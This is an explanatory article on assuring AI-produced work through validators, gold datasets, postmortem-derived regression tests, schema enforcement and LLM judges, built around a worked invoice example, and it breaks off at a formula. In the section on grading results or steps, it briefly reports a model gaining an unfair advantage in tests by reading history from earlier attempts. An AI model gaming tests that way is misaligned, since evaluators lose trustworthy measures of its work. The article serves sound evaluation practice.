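# Validators, gold datasets and tests built from past failures: how far they assure AI-produced work

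## What are validators, gold datasets and postmortem-derived tests?

Validators, gold datasets and postmortem-derived tests are tools for deciding whether to rely on an AI system's work. This work, called the system's *output*, may be a database record, a text, a change to a program, a mathematical proof, or a change to another system, such as a seat booked with an airline. The tools differ in what somebody must know before building them. A validator requires a known rule, a gold dataset requires known right answers, and a postmortem-derived test requires a known past failure.

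A *validator* accepts or rejects a single output. The engineer who writes one needs a rule that acceptable outputs obey, but usually doesn't know the right answer for a given output. A *gold dataset* is a fixed set of cases for which people or another trusted source have already settled the right answers or the criteria for passing. The AI system works through the cases, and a *grader* (code, a person or another model) scores the results. Engineers often call the settled answers "ground truth"; Microsoft's *Ground Truth Curation Process for AI Systems* (2025) defines the term as verified answers that serve as the benchmark for a system's outputs. A *postmortem-derived test* is a permanent test made from a case that caused a failure. The team first writes a *postmortem*, an account of the failure, its causes, why nobody caught it and what will change.

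### One invoice, three checks

Suppose a company uses an AI system to read its suppliers' invoices and write a payment record for each invoice. Each record has six fields: supplier, currency, net amount, tax, total and due date. Marlow Paper sends an invoice for £1,200.00 plus £240.00 tax, due on 5 June. The record should show a total of £1,440.00.

The obvious validator checks that net plus tax equals total. Real invoicing systems apply this rule. Peppol's *BR-CO-15*, from a set of specifications for exchanging electronic invoices, requires the total with VAT to equal the total without VAT plus the VAT, rounded to two decimal places, and marks any breach "fatal". If the AI system reads the total as £1,140.00, the record fails. If it gets every amount right but enters Marlow Packaging, a different firm on the company's books, the record passes and the money goes to the wrong supplier. There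 is a subtler gap too. A system that calculates the total from the net amount and the tax, instead of reading it off the page, will satisfy the rule even when it has misread both. (A check against a schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields and types, would establish less still: that the due date is a date, for instance.)

For the gold dataset, two clerks each enter the same 400 past invoices by hand and settle any differences between their records. The Marlow invoice is among them, so a grader that compares the AI system's records with the clerks' field by field will catch the wrong supplier. If the system gets 360 of the 400 completely right, that result directly measures its accuracy only on those old invoices. Its accuracy on tomorrow's invoices has to be inferred, because nobody has entered them by hand.

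The postmortem-derived test comes from a failure in March, when Marlow sent a credit note, a document by which a supplier gives money back, for £360.00. The AI system recorded it as an ordinary invoice, and the company paid £360.00 that it should have deducted. The validator could not have caught the error, because the figures on a credit note add up too (Peppol applies the same rule to both kinds of document). The clerks' 400 cases happened to include no credit notes. After the postmortem, the team kept this credit note as a test, which the system passes only if it records the amount as a deduction. The test contains a right answer, just as a gold case does, but the team chose the document because of the failure. Nobody had thought to include one like it before.

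The categories overlap. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the AI developer Anthropic advises teams to turn failures that users report into cases in their general test suites, and a team can use a validator's code to grade a gold case. The categories differ more clearly in when they run. The validator runs on every live output, before any money moves, and a record that fails can go to a clerk. The gold dataset runs before a release, when the team wants to swap in a new model or reword its instructions. Postmortem-derived tests run after every change, because any change might bring the old mistake back. They are a kind of *regression test*, which checks that something that used to work, or that somebody fixed, still works. Anthropic expects a pass rate of nearly 100% on regression tests, whereas tests of possible new abilities should start with a low one. A team can also make any of these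 checks a *release gate*, a rule that blocks a change from going live until the named checks pass.

These practices come from different fields. Programmers have long written unit tests, which check one small piece of a program in isolation, and regression tests, which check that old bugs have not returned. Google's *Testing for Reliability* likens regression tests to a gallery of rogue bugs. Google's *Testing Overview* describes a web server team that at one point had user-affecting bugs in more than 80% of its releases. After the team's technical lead required tests with every code change, emergency releases fell by half within a year. This is a before-and-after comparison in one team, so other causes may have contributed. Hand-labelled test sets come from machine learning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces many of their principles to Bill Highleyman's 1959 thesis on recognising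 handwritten characters, whose dataset he posted to other researchers, and credits DARPA, the American defence research agency, with later making shared tests the norm. Postmortems reached AI teams from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. According to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, blameless postmortems began in healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can be fatal.

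### The oracle problem

Testing a program means giving it an input, observing what it does and deciding whether that was right. The last step is often the hardest. Software testers call a procedure for making that decision a *test oracle*, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker drew attention to programs that have no oracle, or whose correct output is too difficult to determine in practice. Such programs are common because people often write a program to get an answer they cannot work out themselves. Checking every output by hand can also make the program unnecessary, as when a company has a clerk enter every invoice to check the AI system.

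Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of 2015, give the idea a precise form. An oracle D is a partial function from a test activity (roughly, an input together with the observed response) to true or false. "Partial" means that for some activities D returns no verdict at all. They then posit an ideal oracle G, the ground truth, which covers every case and is always right, and which nobody can have except for trivial programs. Against G they define two virtues:

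- D is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a): whatever it accepts really is right.
- D is *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a): whatever is right, it accepts.

In general, an oracle cannot be both sound and complete. The invoice rule is nearly complete but far from sound. If the clerks made no mistakes, their gold dataset is close to both on its 400 invoices, but it does not cover any other invoice.

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle came from. In 317 it came from a specification of correct behaviour, and in 245 the researchers derived it from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 relied on faults that are obvious in any program, like a crash. Only 56 dealt with how to cope without an automatic oracle, which much AI work now has to do.

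Language models make the problem worse, because one input can have many acceptable outputs. In *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard software test, which checks that the actual result equals the expected one, breaks down when the result is free text. An invoice is a mild case, since its total has one right value. If the same system has to write to Marlow Paper disputing a charge, there are thousands of good letters, and none of them need match the one in the gold dataset. The substitutes that Ma and colleagues discuss include measuring similarity in meaning, which requires somebody to pick a threshold, and using an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output and may be inconsistent or biased. They don't conclude that the older methods are obsolete. Ordinary tests still work on the large amount of ordinary code around the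 model that parses formats, extracts fields and retries failed requests.

When there is no oracle, testers can use metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between outputs without needing the right value of either. If a tester scans the Marlow invoice twice, the second time slightly crooked, the two records should agree. A difference means at least one record is wrong, but matching records can both be wrong, since the system may have picked Marlow Packaging both times.

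This example shows the general problem. The company wants to know whether it is about to pay the right amount to the right firm on the right day. It can easily check only whether three numbers add up, how the system did on 400 old invoices, and whether the system has repeated March's mistake. Each of these is a *proxy*, something people measure in place of the quality that matters to them.

A proxy is good evidence only if there is reason to think it tracks what it stands for. *Assurance* is justified confidence in a stated claim about the work, based on evidence and an argument linking that evidence to the claim. A pass from the validator settles the claim that the figures in a record add up, but it is much weaker evidence that the company owes this money to this supplier. To rely on it for the second claim, someone has to argue that most of the system's mistakes would stop the figures adding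 up. Google treats a regression test that passes before and after a change as showing that the system behaves the same way in one specific respect. This reduces uncertainty about the change but doesn't establish that the behaviour was right to begin with.

Google also warns that passing tests doesn't necessarily prove a service reliable, while failing them generally proves that it isn't. The second claim needs some care with AI systems, because a good result can fail a test that didn't anticipate it. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in a public benchmark because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, which led to a better result for the customer than the one the test's designers had in mind.

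### How much a pass is worth

The *false-accept rate* is the share of bad outputs that a check passes, and the *false-reject rate* is the share of good outputs that it fails. A sound oracle has a false-accept rate of zero, and a complete one has a false-reject rate of zero.

Neither number is what the company wants to know, though. It has a record that passed, and it wants the probability that the record is good. Call the share of bad outputs before any checking *b*, the false-accept rate *a* and the false-reject rate *r*. Bayes' rule gives

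P(good | pass) = P(pass | good) × P(good) / P(pass)

A record can pass by being good and escaping a false reject, which has probability (1 − r)(1 − b), or by being bad and slipping through, which has probability ab. The denominator is the sum of the two:

P(good | pass) = (1 − r)(1 − b) / [(1 − r)(1 − b) + ab]

Suppose that 10% of the AI system's records are bad, and that the validator passes 98% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. (A good record might fail because the supplier's invoice contains a one-penny error that the system copied faithfully.) The formula gives 0.882 / 0.922, so about 95.7% of the records that pass are good and about 4.3% are bad. Out of 1,000 records, 900 are good and 882 of those pass, while 100 are bad and 40 of those pass. The company makes 922 payments, of which 40 are wrong, and sends the other 78 records to a clerk, who finds nothing wrong with 18 of them.

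So a check that stops most bad records has cut the error rate by a little more than half, from 10% to 4.3%. Lowering the false-reject rate to zero would give the clerk less to read but would barely improve the payments, since 4.3% of what passes would still be bad. Halving the false-accept rate to 20% brings the figure down to 2.2%. The quality of the system before the check matters as much as the check does, so we can't tell what a pass means without knowing how many records were bad to start with. With the original validator, if 1% of the records are bad to start with, about 0.4% of those that pass are bad; if 30% are bad to start with, about 15% are.

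The false-accept rate isn't a fixed property of the validator either, because it depends on which mistakes the system makes. Suppose the 60 bad records the validator caught had totals that didn't add up, and the 40 it missed had wrong suppliers or dates. The company then installs a new model that always adds correctly but makes just as many of the other mistakes. Now 40 records in 1,000 are bad and all 40 pass, so the false-accept rate has risen from 40% to 100% even though the rule is the same. The clerk's pile shrinks from 78 records to about 19, but the share of payments that are wrong barely falls, from 4.3% to about 4.1%. The shift in this example is accidental, but developers who train or select a system on its pass rate also push the false-accept rate up. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, cites Goodhart's law as the standard caution against putting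 a statistical measure under competitive pressure.

The 40% false-accept rate also has to be measured, which means finding the bad outputs that passed. That takes an oracle, which was missing in the first place. Rejected records are set aside for a clerk, but the wrong payments look exactly like the right ones. With the original model, a clerk checking passed records against the invoices would read about 23 of them for every error found. The gold dataset makes this easier because the clerks have already settled the answers for its 400 invoices. Someone can run the validator on the system's records for those invoices and count how many of the wrong ones it accepts. Here 40 of the 400 records are wrong and the validator would be expected to accept 16 of them, so the whole calculation would depend on those 16 records.

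## What does a format check guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Before a company can add up the figures in a payment record, or compare them with a clerk's, its software has to find the figures. So the first check on an AI system's output is usually a check of its form. A common format is JSON, a plain-text notation that pairs the name of each field with a value. *JSON Schema* is a standard language for describing which fields, types and values a JSON record must have. A schema for the Marlow record might look like this:

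```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "required": ["supplier", "currency", "net", "tax", "total", "due_date"],
  "properties": {
    "supplier": {"type": "string"},
    "currency": {"enum": ["GBP", "EUR", "USD"]},
    "net":      {"type": "number"},
    "tax":      {"type": "number"},
    "total":    {"type": "number"},
    "due_date": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^\\d{4}-\\d{2}-\\d{2}$"}
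  }
}
```

The format check requires all six fields and forbids any others. The currency must be one of three codes, and the due date must be four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens. The amounts must be JSON numbers, which have no quotation marks, currency signs or thousands separators, so £1,440.00 is written as 1440.00.

### Checking afterwards and trying again

One way to enforce the schema is to let the model write freely and check the result. A parser turns the text into fields, but an error such as a stray comma can make it fail. A validator then checks the fields against the schema. If either step fails, the software asks the model again, often with the error message attached. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, which concerns a company that sells the rival method, calls these retry loops expensive, slow and unreliable, since nothing guarantees that a later attempt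 will succeed.

If each attempt failed independently with probability f, then k attempts would all fail with probability f^k. At a failure rate of 20%, three attempts would leave fewer than 1% of invoices without a valid record. But two attempts by the same model at the same invoice aren't independent. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, drew three samples at each of three settings of randomness and found that the formatting failures persisted. A model that puts the total in quotation marks once will probably do it again, unless the error message changes its behaviour. (Retrying until a check on the *content* passes is riskier, because it favours whatever mistakes that check misses.)

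### Constrained decoding, token by token

The alternative, *constrained decoding*, stops the model from writing an invalid record. A language model writes in tokens, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the software picks a token. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 has one of 262,000, according to *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

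Take the total on the Marlow invoice. Before the model starts, the software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text. The line that makes the total a number becomes, roughly, "an optional minus sign, then digits, then optionally a decimal point and more digits". The model then writes the record as far as `"total": `. At this point a checker works out which tokens may come next. Li and colleagues define that set as

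c(x) = {v ∈ V : there is some y such that xvy ∈ L}

where x is the text so far, V is the vocabulary and L is the set of all valid texts. In words, a token is allowed if at least one way of finishing the record validly would remain. After `"total": ` that means a digit or a minus sign (ignoring spaces, and tokens that contain several digits).

The software now masks everything else. As Sun, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding*, describe it, the software sets the logit of each invalid token to minus infinity, so that softmax gives it a probability of zero. The probabilities of the remaining tokens grow in proportion until they sum to one:

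p′(v | x) = p(v | x) / Σ p(w | x), summing over every w in c(x)

Suppose the model was inclined to write the total as text:

| Next token | Probability before | Permitted? | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.55 | no | 0 |
| `£` | 0.15 | no | 0 |
| `1` | 0.27 | yes | 0.90 |
| any other digit | 0.03 | yes | 0.10 |

The permitted tokens had a total probability of 0.30, so the software divides each probability by 0.30. It picks `1`, adds it to the text and repeats this for the next token. Masking leaves the digit 1 nine times as likely as the other digits together, as it was before. At this step the mask adds no information about what is printed on the invoice.

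Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that the procedure slowed one current engine by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

### What the guarantee covers

This record satisfies every line of the schema:

```json
{"supplier": "Marlow Paper", "currency": "GBP",
 "net": 1200.00, "tax": 240.00, "total": 1140.00,
 "due_date": "2026-06-05"}
```

The total should be 1440.00. JSON Schema has no standard way to require that one number be the sum of two others, so the company needs a separate check for the total, like Peppol's rule. A due date of 2026-99-99 would also pass, because the pattern only requires digits in the right places.

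Constrained decoding guarantees that the text parses, that it contains the six fields and no others, and that each value has a permitted type and pattern. This holds only if the model finishes the record before it hits its length limit and the software supports every feature the schema uses.

A correctly written validator is a sound and complete oracle for whether a record conforms to its schema, which is rare among oracles. It is neither sound nor complete for whether the record is right, since it accepts the wrong total above and rejects a record with the right total in quotation marks. Once constrained decoding is in place, every finished record passes, good or bad. The false-accept rate is then 100% and the false-reject rate zero, so the formula for P(good | pass) reduces to 1 − b, the share of records that were good anyway, and a pass, though still necessary, is no longer evidence that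 a record is good.

### How often valid records are wrong

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) scored the format and content of 21 models' output separately. Each model received a text, a question and a schema, and had to return a JSON record. The 5,000 text cases came from Wikipedia passages, the 209 image cases from scanned documents and the 115 audio cases from meetings. All the models worked from transcripts, so the errors didn't come from their ability to process images or audio. On the text cases, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's records satisfied the schema, but only 82.5% of the values matched the reference answer and only 48.6% of the records were entirely correct. The best model for each type of source got 83.0% of values right on text, 67.2% on images and 23.7% on audio. In one audio case, the reference answer gave a product's target market as people aged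 15 to 35, but a model wrote "25 to 35".

Some of these errors come from strict scoring, which marks "United States" wrong when the reference answer is "American" and also rejects the right items in the wrong order. With partial credit for overlapping words, the best audio model's score rises from 23.7% to 46.4%. Singh and colleagues also switched reasoning off wherever they could, so the same models might do better in ordinary use. But the gap between correct format and correct content is too wide for scoring alone to explain.

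Three studies tested whether enforcing the schema would narrow the gap. Singh and colleagues tested three models on the audio cases. Verma used function calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark. The model had to name a program function and supply its arguments, and a checker compared each call with the expected one. Chavan tested five small models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 tasks that included generating records, calling functions and extracting data from receipts and business cards. The table shows some of their results, with each study's own measure of correct content.

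| Study | Model | Valid: without → with enforcement | Correct: without → with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 100% | 55.5% → 55.5% |
| Verma | Mistral-7B | 100% → 100% | 54.5% → 54.5% |
| Verma | Qwen3-8B | 84.5% → 100% | 52.0% → 57.5% |
| Singh and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% |
| Singh and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% |
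| Chavan | Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% → 100% | 77.1% → 98.6% |
| Chavan | Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% → 100% | 87.1% → 94.3% |

Verma found that the schema didn't improve accuracy where the format was already valid. For Qwen3-8B, it raised validity by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5. Verma thinks the schema recovered calls that were right in substance but that the parser couldn't read. The published figures can't confirm this because they don't track individual calls. If the calls that were already valid stayed the same, only about a third of the newly valid calls were right, compared with 62% of those already valid.

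A schema can't indicate when a model shouldn't call a function at all. When none of the available functions suited the request, Mistral-7B refrained from calling one in only 46% of cases.

Chavan's gains are much larger, and the individual tasks help explain them. On the receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks. Forcing them to write numbers raised their score from zero to full marks, because they had read the prices correctly. Another task required two function calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the first, with or without the constraint, and the schema allowed this because it required at least one call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan calls this a "hollow rescue". It still received full marks because the scoring of function calls checked that each argument was present, but not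 that it made sense.

The study is small, however. Only the six extraction and function-calling tasks had expected values. A single low score among fourteen, the 0.2 on the two-call task, would account for about all of Qwen3-0.6B's shortfall under constraint.

### Can a constraint make the content worse?

Requiring a set format has so far mostly been harmless or helpful, but *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported a significant decline in reasoning when models had to answer in formats like JSON. It also found that the requirement improved performance on some classification tasks, and suggests that a narrower range of possible answers prevents errors there.

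The best-known reply is Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, published in November 2024 by .txt, a company whose business is structured generation. Kurt focused on a task in which the model joins the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B had scored about 70% in free text and under 10% in JSON. But the JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. The free-text scores also benefited from a second language model, which picked out the final answer from each response. When Kurt applied a strict pattern to the same stored responses, the score fell from 57% to 35%. With matched prompts, the model scored 73% with unconstrained JSON and 77% with constrained JSON. Constraining the output also brought small gains on two other tasks.

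That refutes the claim of a dramatic loss, but it is weak evidence for a gain, because four points on 150 questions is only six answers from one model. In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo accepted Kurt's criticisms but still reached the opposite conclusion.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) provides better evidence of harm. It kept the problems fixed and changed only how the models had to answer. Three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters each attempted 1,000 short puzzles on arithmetic, logic and similar topics. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs were valid and 19.7% contained the right answer, though not always in a valid record. Under an enforced schema with room only for the answer, all the outputs were valid but 11.0% were right.

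A company using such a model would see its validator's rejects drop from 385 per 1,000 outputs to practically none, rather than the fall in accuracy. With the prompt alone, 120 of the 1,000 records are valid and right, and 495 are valid but wrong. With the enforced schema, 110 are right and about 890 are wrong.

Ray's calendar test isolates the effect better, because every output was valid in both conditions. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% when the software enforced the same format. Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. In one, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes. These are very small models on artificial tasks, and one of the three in the main test, SmolLM2, did better with the schema than without it.

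Two larger comparisons disagree about where the harm comes from. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on competition maths, graduate science, logic puzzles and writing. For the six models with public weights, just asking for a format lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Verma argues the opposite in a chapter titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". On 200 grade-school maths problems, asking for JSON helped two of the three models Verma tested, while masking lowered accuracy by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points.

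The choice of models explains part of the conflict. The 25.3-point figure is for Llama-3.1-8B, which Lee and colleagues didn't test. But both studies tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, and asking for a format lowered its average score by 6.6 points in one study and raised it by 4.2 in the other. The studies used different tasks, prompts and scoring, any of which could be responsible. Verma's first run showed an apparent loss of 27 points from asking for a format, which disappeared when Verma found that the free-text answers had hit a length limit before reaching their conclusions. I wouldn't apply either average to a new system. Both studies suggest that the harm varies greatly between models, and Lee and colleagues found little or none in three newer commercial models when the prompt asked for a format without enforcing it.

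### Why the answer might change

The simplest explanation is that the format leaves the model no room to work through the problem. With Ray's answer-only schema, which allows no intermediate steps, the share of right answers on two-step arithmetic fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. The remedy is to let the model reason first and impose the format afterwards. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write a text freely and then convert it to LaTeX, a typesetting format, in a second pass, which cut the loss of quality from 6.8 points to 0.5. The second pass requires another call to the model and can introduce errors. Reasoning first also matters less for an invoice, where most of the work is copying. Lack of room for reasoning doesn't explain the failure in Ray's calendar test, where the model only had to copy the number 30, and Ray doesn't establish what caused it.

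Masking can also lead a model into a wrong value, because the checker ensures only that *some* valid ending remains, not that the model was likely to write it. Suppose the model has just written `1` for the Marlow total and, without the mask, would continue with `,440.00` seven times in ten and `440.00` the other three. JSON doesn't allow the thousands separator, but it allows a comma here because a comma ends the number and introduces the next field. So seven times in ten the model writes the comma, the mask forces it on to the due date, and the record gives the total as £1.

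What the company would prefer is the model's own distribution over *complete* outputs with the invalid ones removed:

p(output) ∝ p_model(output) × 1[output is valid]

Here 1[...] equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. This rule excludes outputs with a thousands separator, so nearly all the probability goes to 1440.00. Computing the resulting distribution exactly is intractable, so researchers approximate it by sampling. Lee and colleagues doubt that this can recover most of the lost accuracy, because most of the loss they measured was present before any masking. It might help much more with a model like Verma's Llama-3.1-8B.

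Large schemas cause a different problem. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 35 PDF documents, with schemas of 12 to 369 fields. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 attempts produced a valid record. With the providers' own enforcement switched on, which is meant to guarantee validity, the number fell to 77. Most of the drop came from the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid records before but which all three providers refused to accept for enforcement. No model produced a valid record with the 369-field schema for financial filings in either mode.

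Enforcement had a mixed effect on content. GPT-5's share of correct fields fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on credit agreements but rose from zero to 32.3% on research papers. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that enforcement prevents a model that has trouble with part of a record from skipping that part and preserving the rest, but they didn't test this.

### What format checks are good for

A format check makes some failures obvious. In the first round of Ferguson and colleagues' experiment, 103 attempts failed: 41 returned nothing, 31 had a trailing comma, 20 hit a page limit, 9 broke off early and 2 exceeded the model's input limit. Software can detect all of these without knowing anything about the document, and can then retry or call a person. But about 27% of the fields in the valid records were wrong, and finding those errors required people who had read the documents.

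Constrained decoding can hide some problems that a format check would otherwise reveal. If a coffee stain covers the total on an invoice, an unconstrained model may write "illegible", which fails the schema and sends the record to a clerk. A constrained model has to write a number, so the record passes. The company can allow null, JSON's empty value, and send any record with a null total to the clerk, but this works only if the model chooses null over a guess.

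A format check also makes further checks possible. Software can't add a net amount to a tax if one is a number and the other is a sentence, and it can't compare a record field by field with a clerk's version unless both have the same fields. Ferguson and colleagues use the schema to specify how each field is marked in this comparison. An identifier must match exactly, an amount can differ by a small tolerance, and a name need only match in meaning.

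## How are checks on content written, and who checks the checks?

Once a record has the right form, software can check its content. Every content check compares the record with something someone has to supply: a rule, a list of suppliers, the invoice itself, a second version of the invoice, the company's ledger or a written criterion. The credit note Marlow Paper sent in March shows how much the choice matters. Suppose it showed a net amount of £300.00, tax of £60.00, a total of £360.00 and a settlement date of 31 March. The AI system copied all of these correctly, but it entered the amounts as positive, meaning money to pay, when they should have been negative.

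### From arithmetic to judgement

The easiest check compares the fields with each other. Net plus tax should equal the total, and the tax should be a legal percentage of the net amount. The second rule catches some errors that the first misses. If the system misreads Marlow's £1,200.00 as £1,300.00 and calculates the total instead of reading it, the figures add up, but the £240.00 tax is then about 18.5% of the net amount, which isn't a British tax rate. An invoice that mixes goods taxed at different rates would also fail the second rule, so it wrongly rejects some valid invoices. The credit note passes both rules.

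A lookup compares the record with a list kept elsewhere. If the system invents a supplier called Marlow Papers, the company's supplier list will show that no such firm exists. If the system wrongly records Marlow Packaging, which does exist, software has to look up something more specific, such as the VAT number printed on the invoice, to find that the bill came from Marlow Paper. The credit note passes again because it comes from a real supplier and quotes the real number of the order it partly refunds.

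Errors in the list also cause lookups to give wrong results. A missing supplier makes a good record fail, and an outdated entry can let a bad one through. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) included such errors in an experiment on checking whether clauses in documents were still current. It ran the same lookup on an intact registry, one with half its entries dropped and one with 10% spurious entries.

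The next check tests whether the source document supports the record. Software searches the invoice for each value, and it finds neither £1,140.00 nor "Marlow Packaging" on the page. It can still miss a value taken from the wrong place, such as an invoice date entered as the due date. The incorrect credit note record passes because 300, 60 and 360 are all printed on the note. A crude version of this check would even reject the correct record, which has negative amounts, because the note has no minus signs. For longer texts, Anthropic recommends checking both that the sources support each claim and that the text includes certain key facts, because a report can be fully supported and still leave out the main point.

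Metamorphic testing, the method behind the crooked scan of the Marlow invoice, compares outputs for related inputs. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). The tester writes a metamorphic relation, which is a rule for how the output should change or stay the same when the input changes in a known way. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a relation R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, where X is the set of inputs, Y is the set of outputs and n is the number of runs compared. With two runs of a system f, the test passes if (x₁, x₂, f(x₁), f(x₂)) belongs to R. For example, doubling every amount on an invoice should double all three amounts in the record and leave the supplier and date unchanged. The tester can use one relation on any number of invoices without a clerk having to enter them.

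A violation doesn't always mean the system is wrong, particularly with ordinary language, where swapping a word for a near-synonym can change the right answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual review of 937 violations, of which about 60% were real faults.

The credit note passes here too, because the system makes the same mistake every time. A crooked scan gives the same positive amounts, and doubling the figures gives 600, 120 and 720. A relation requiring the amounts to change sign when the heading changes from "Invoice" to "Credit note" would catch the error. But somebody would have to think of credit notes to write that relation, and nobody had thought of them before March.

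Inspecting the resulting state means looking at what the system has changed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task by using software tools, which ends a conversation by announcing that it has booked a flight. The check is whether the airline's database contains the reservation. In the invoice case, the check is whether the ledger shows the correct balance. Suppose the company owed Marlow £900.00 before the credit note arrived. It should then owe £540.00, but the ledger shows £1,260.00. Marlow's monthly statement shows £540.00, so someone who compares the two before the money goes out can find the error and stop the payment. In a test environment, the engineer sets the opening balance and can calculate the correct result without a statement.

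An LLM judge can apply a criterion that is hard to write as code. The company gives it the document, the record and an instruction such as "Fail the record if it would increase what we owe when the document reduces it." If the judge applies this criterion correctly, it fails the credit note's record. *AI Evals*, a practical guide for engineers, recommends using a separate judge for each type of failure. It also recommends a pass or fail verdict instead of a score from 1 to 5, because people differ over what separates a 3 from a 4. Anthropic suggests also letting the judge answer "Unknown" so that it doesn't have to guess. Nobody has to foresee credit notes to write a broad criterion such as "Is this record right?", but it is harder to find out how well a judge applies it.

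### Should a check grade the result or the steps?

An agent leaves behind a final state and a transcript of the steps it took. Anthropic advises teams to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took. Agents regularly find other valid routes, so good work can fail the rigid tests that engineers are often tempted to write, which require certain tool calls in a certain order. For example, it doesn't matter to the company whether its system looks up the supplier before or after reading the total.

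Checking the steps can catch a bad process that produces a good result. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the history left from earlier attempts at the task. A check on the final state alone would have counted those runs by Claude as ordinary successes.

Sometimes the customer is entitled to a particular step as well as the right result. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's agent, which takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand and must not place an order until the customer has confirmed it. If the agent places the right order without asking, the database will still show the correct order. In one test conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm anyway. The agent should first compare the allergy with the dairy items already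 in the cart. A check that only looks for the requested order in the database would pass an agent that skipped this comparison.

The two sides differ little in practice. Anthropic's own example of a test for a refund agent requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and limits the size of the refund. A reasonable rule is to check a step if skipping it would be a fault even if the result were good. If a company requires a clerk to approve payments above £1,000, its tests should check for that approval but not prescribe the other steps.

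### Measuring a check's errors

To validate a check, people label a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the team runs the check on the same outputs and counts its mistakes. For an LLM judge, *AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure. The team may put 10–20% of them in the judge's instructions as examples. It uses another 40–45% to revise those instructions and saves the rest for a single final test, because each revision fits the judge more closely to the examples that prompted it.

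Finding enough bad outputs is the hard part. *AI Evals* suggests 30 to 50 failing examples in each of the two larger groups. If 10% of the company's records are bad, a clerk would have to read 600 to 1,000 records at random to find the 60 to 100 needed. The clerk also shouldn't see the judge's verdict before labelling a record. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it.

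The company can get bad outputs more quickly by making them. It can copy 100 records that it knows to be right and plant faults in the copies, for example by changing a digit in one total, swapping the supplier in another and removing the minus sign from a credit note. A check that fails everything would catch every planted fault, so *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* pairs each fault with a matched control and subtracts the false-alarm rate on the controls from the catch rate. For the validator described earlier, which stops 60% of bad records and 2% of good ones, the difference would be 58 percentage points if the planted faults resembled the real ones.

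Planted faults may not resemble real ones, which is the main weakness of testing checks this way. Before March, a tester would probably have changed digits and names, and a check that caught every such change could still have missed the credit note.

Planted faults also make a judge's own task easier. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real scientific papers with planted errors, and panels of three LLM judges marked the reviews. When the judges only had to decide whether a review had found a listed error, their votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, where 1 would mean identical votes. When they had to decide without a list whether a criticism of an unaltered paper was justified, the correlation was only 0.32 to 0.58. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) also gave its judge an answer key, consisting of evidence of known security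 flaws. The judge agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings and wrongly rejected a match in the other two. Results like these don't carry over to judges that work without an answer key.

### How closely do LLM judges agree with experts?

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that compared LLM judges with experts and found agreement of 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Raw agreement can flatter a judge, though. If 90% of records are right, a judge that passes everything agrees with the clerks 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

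κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

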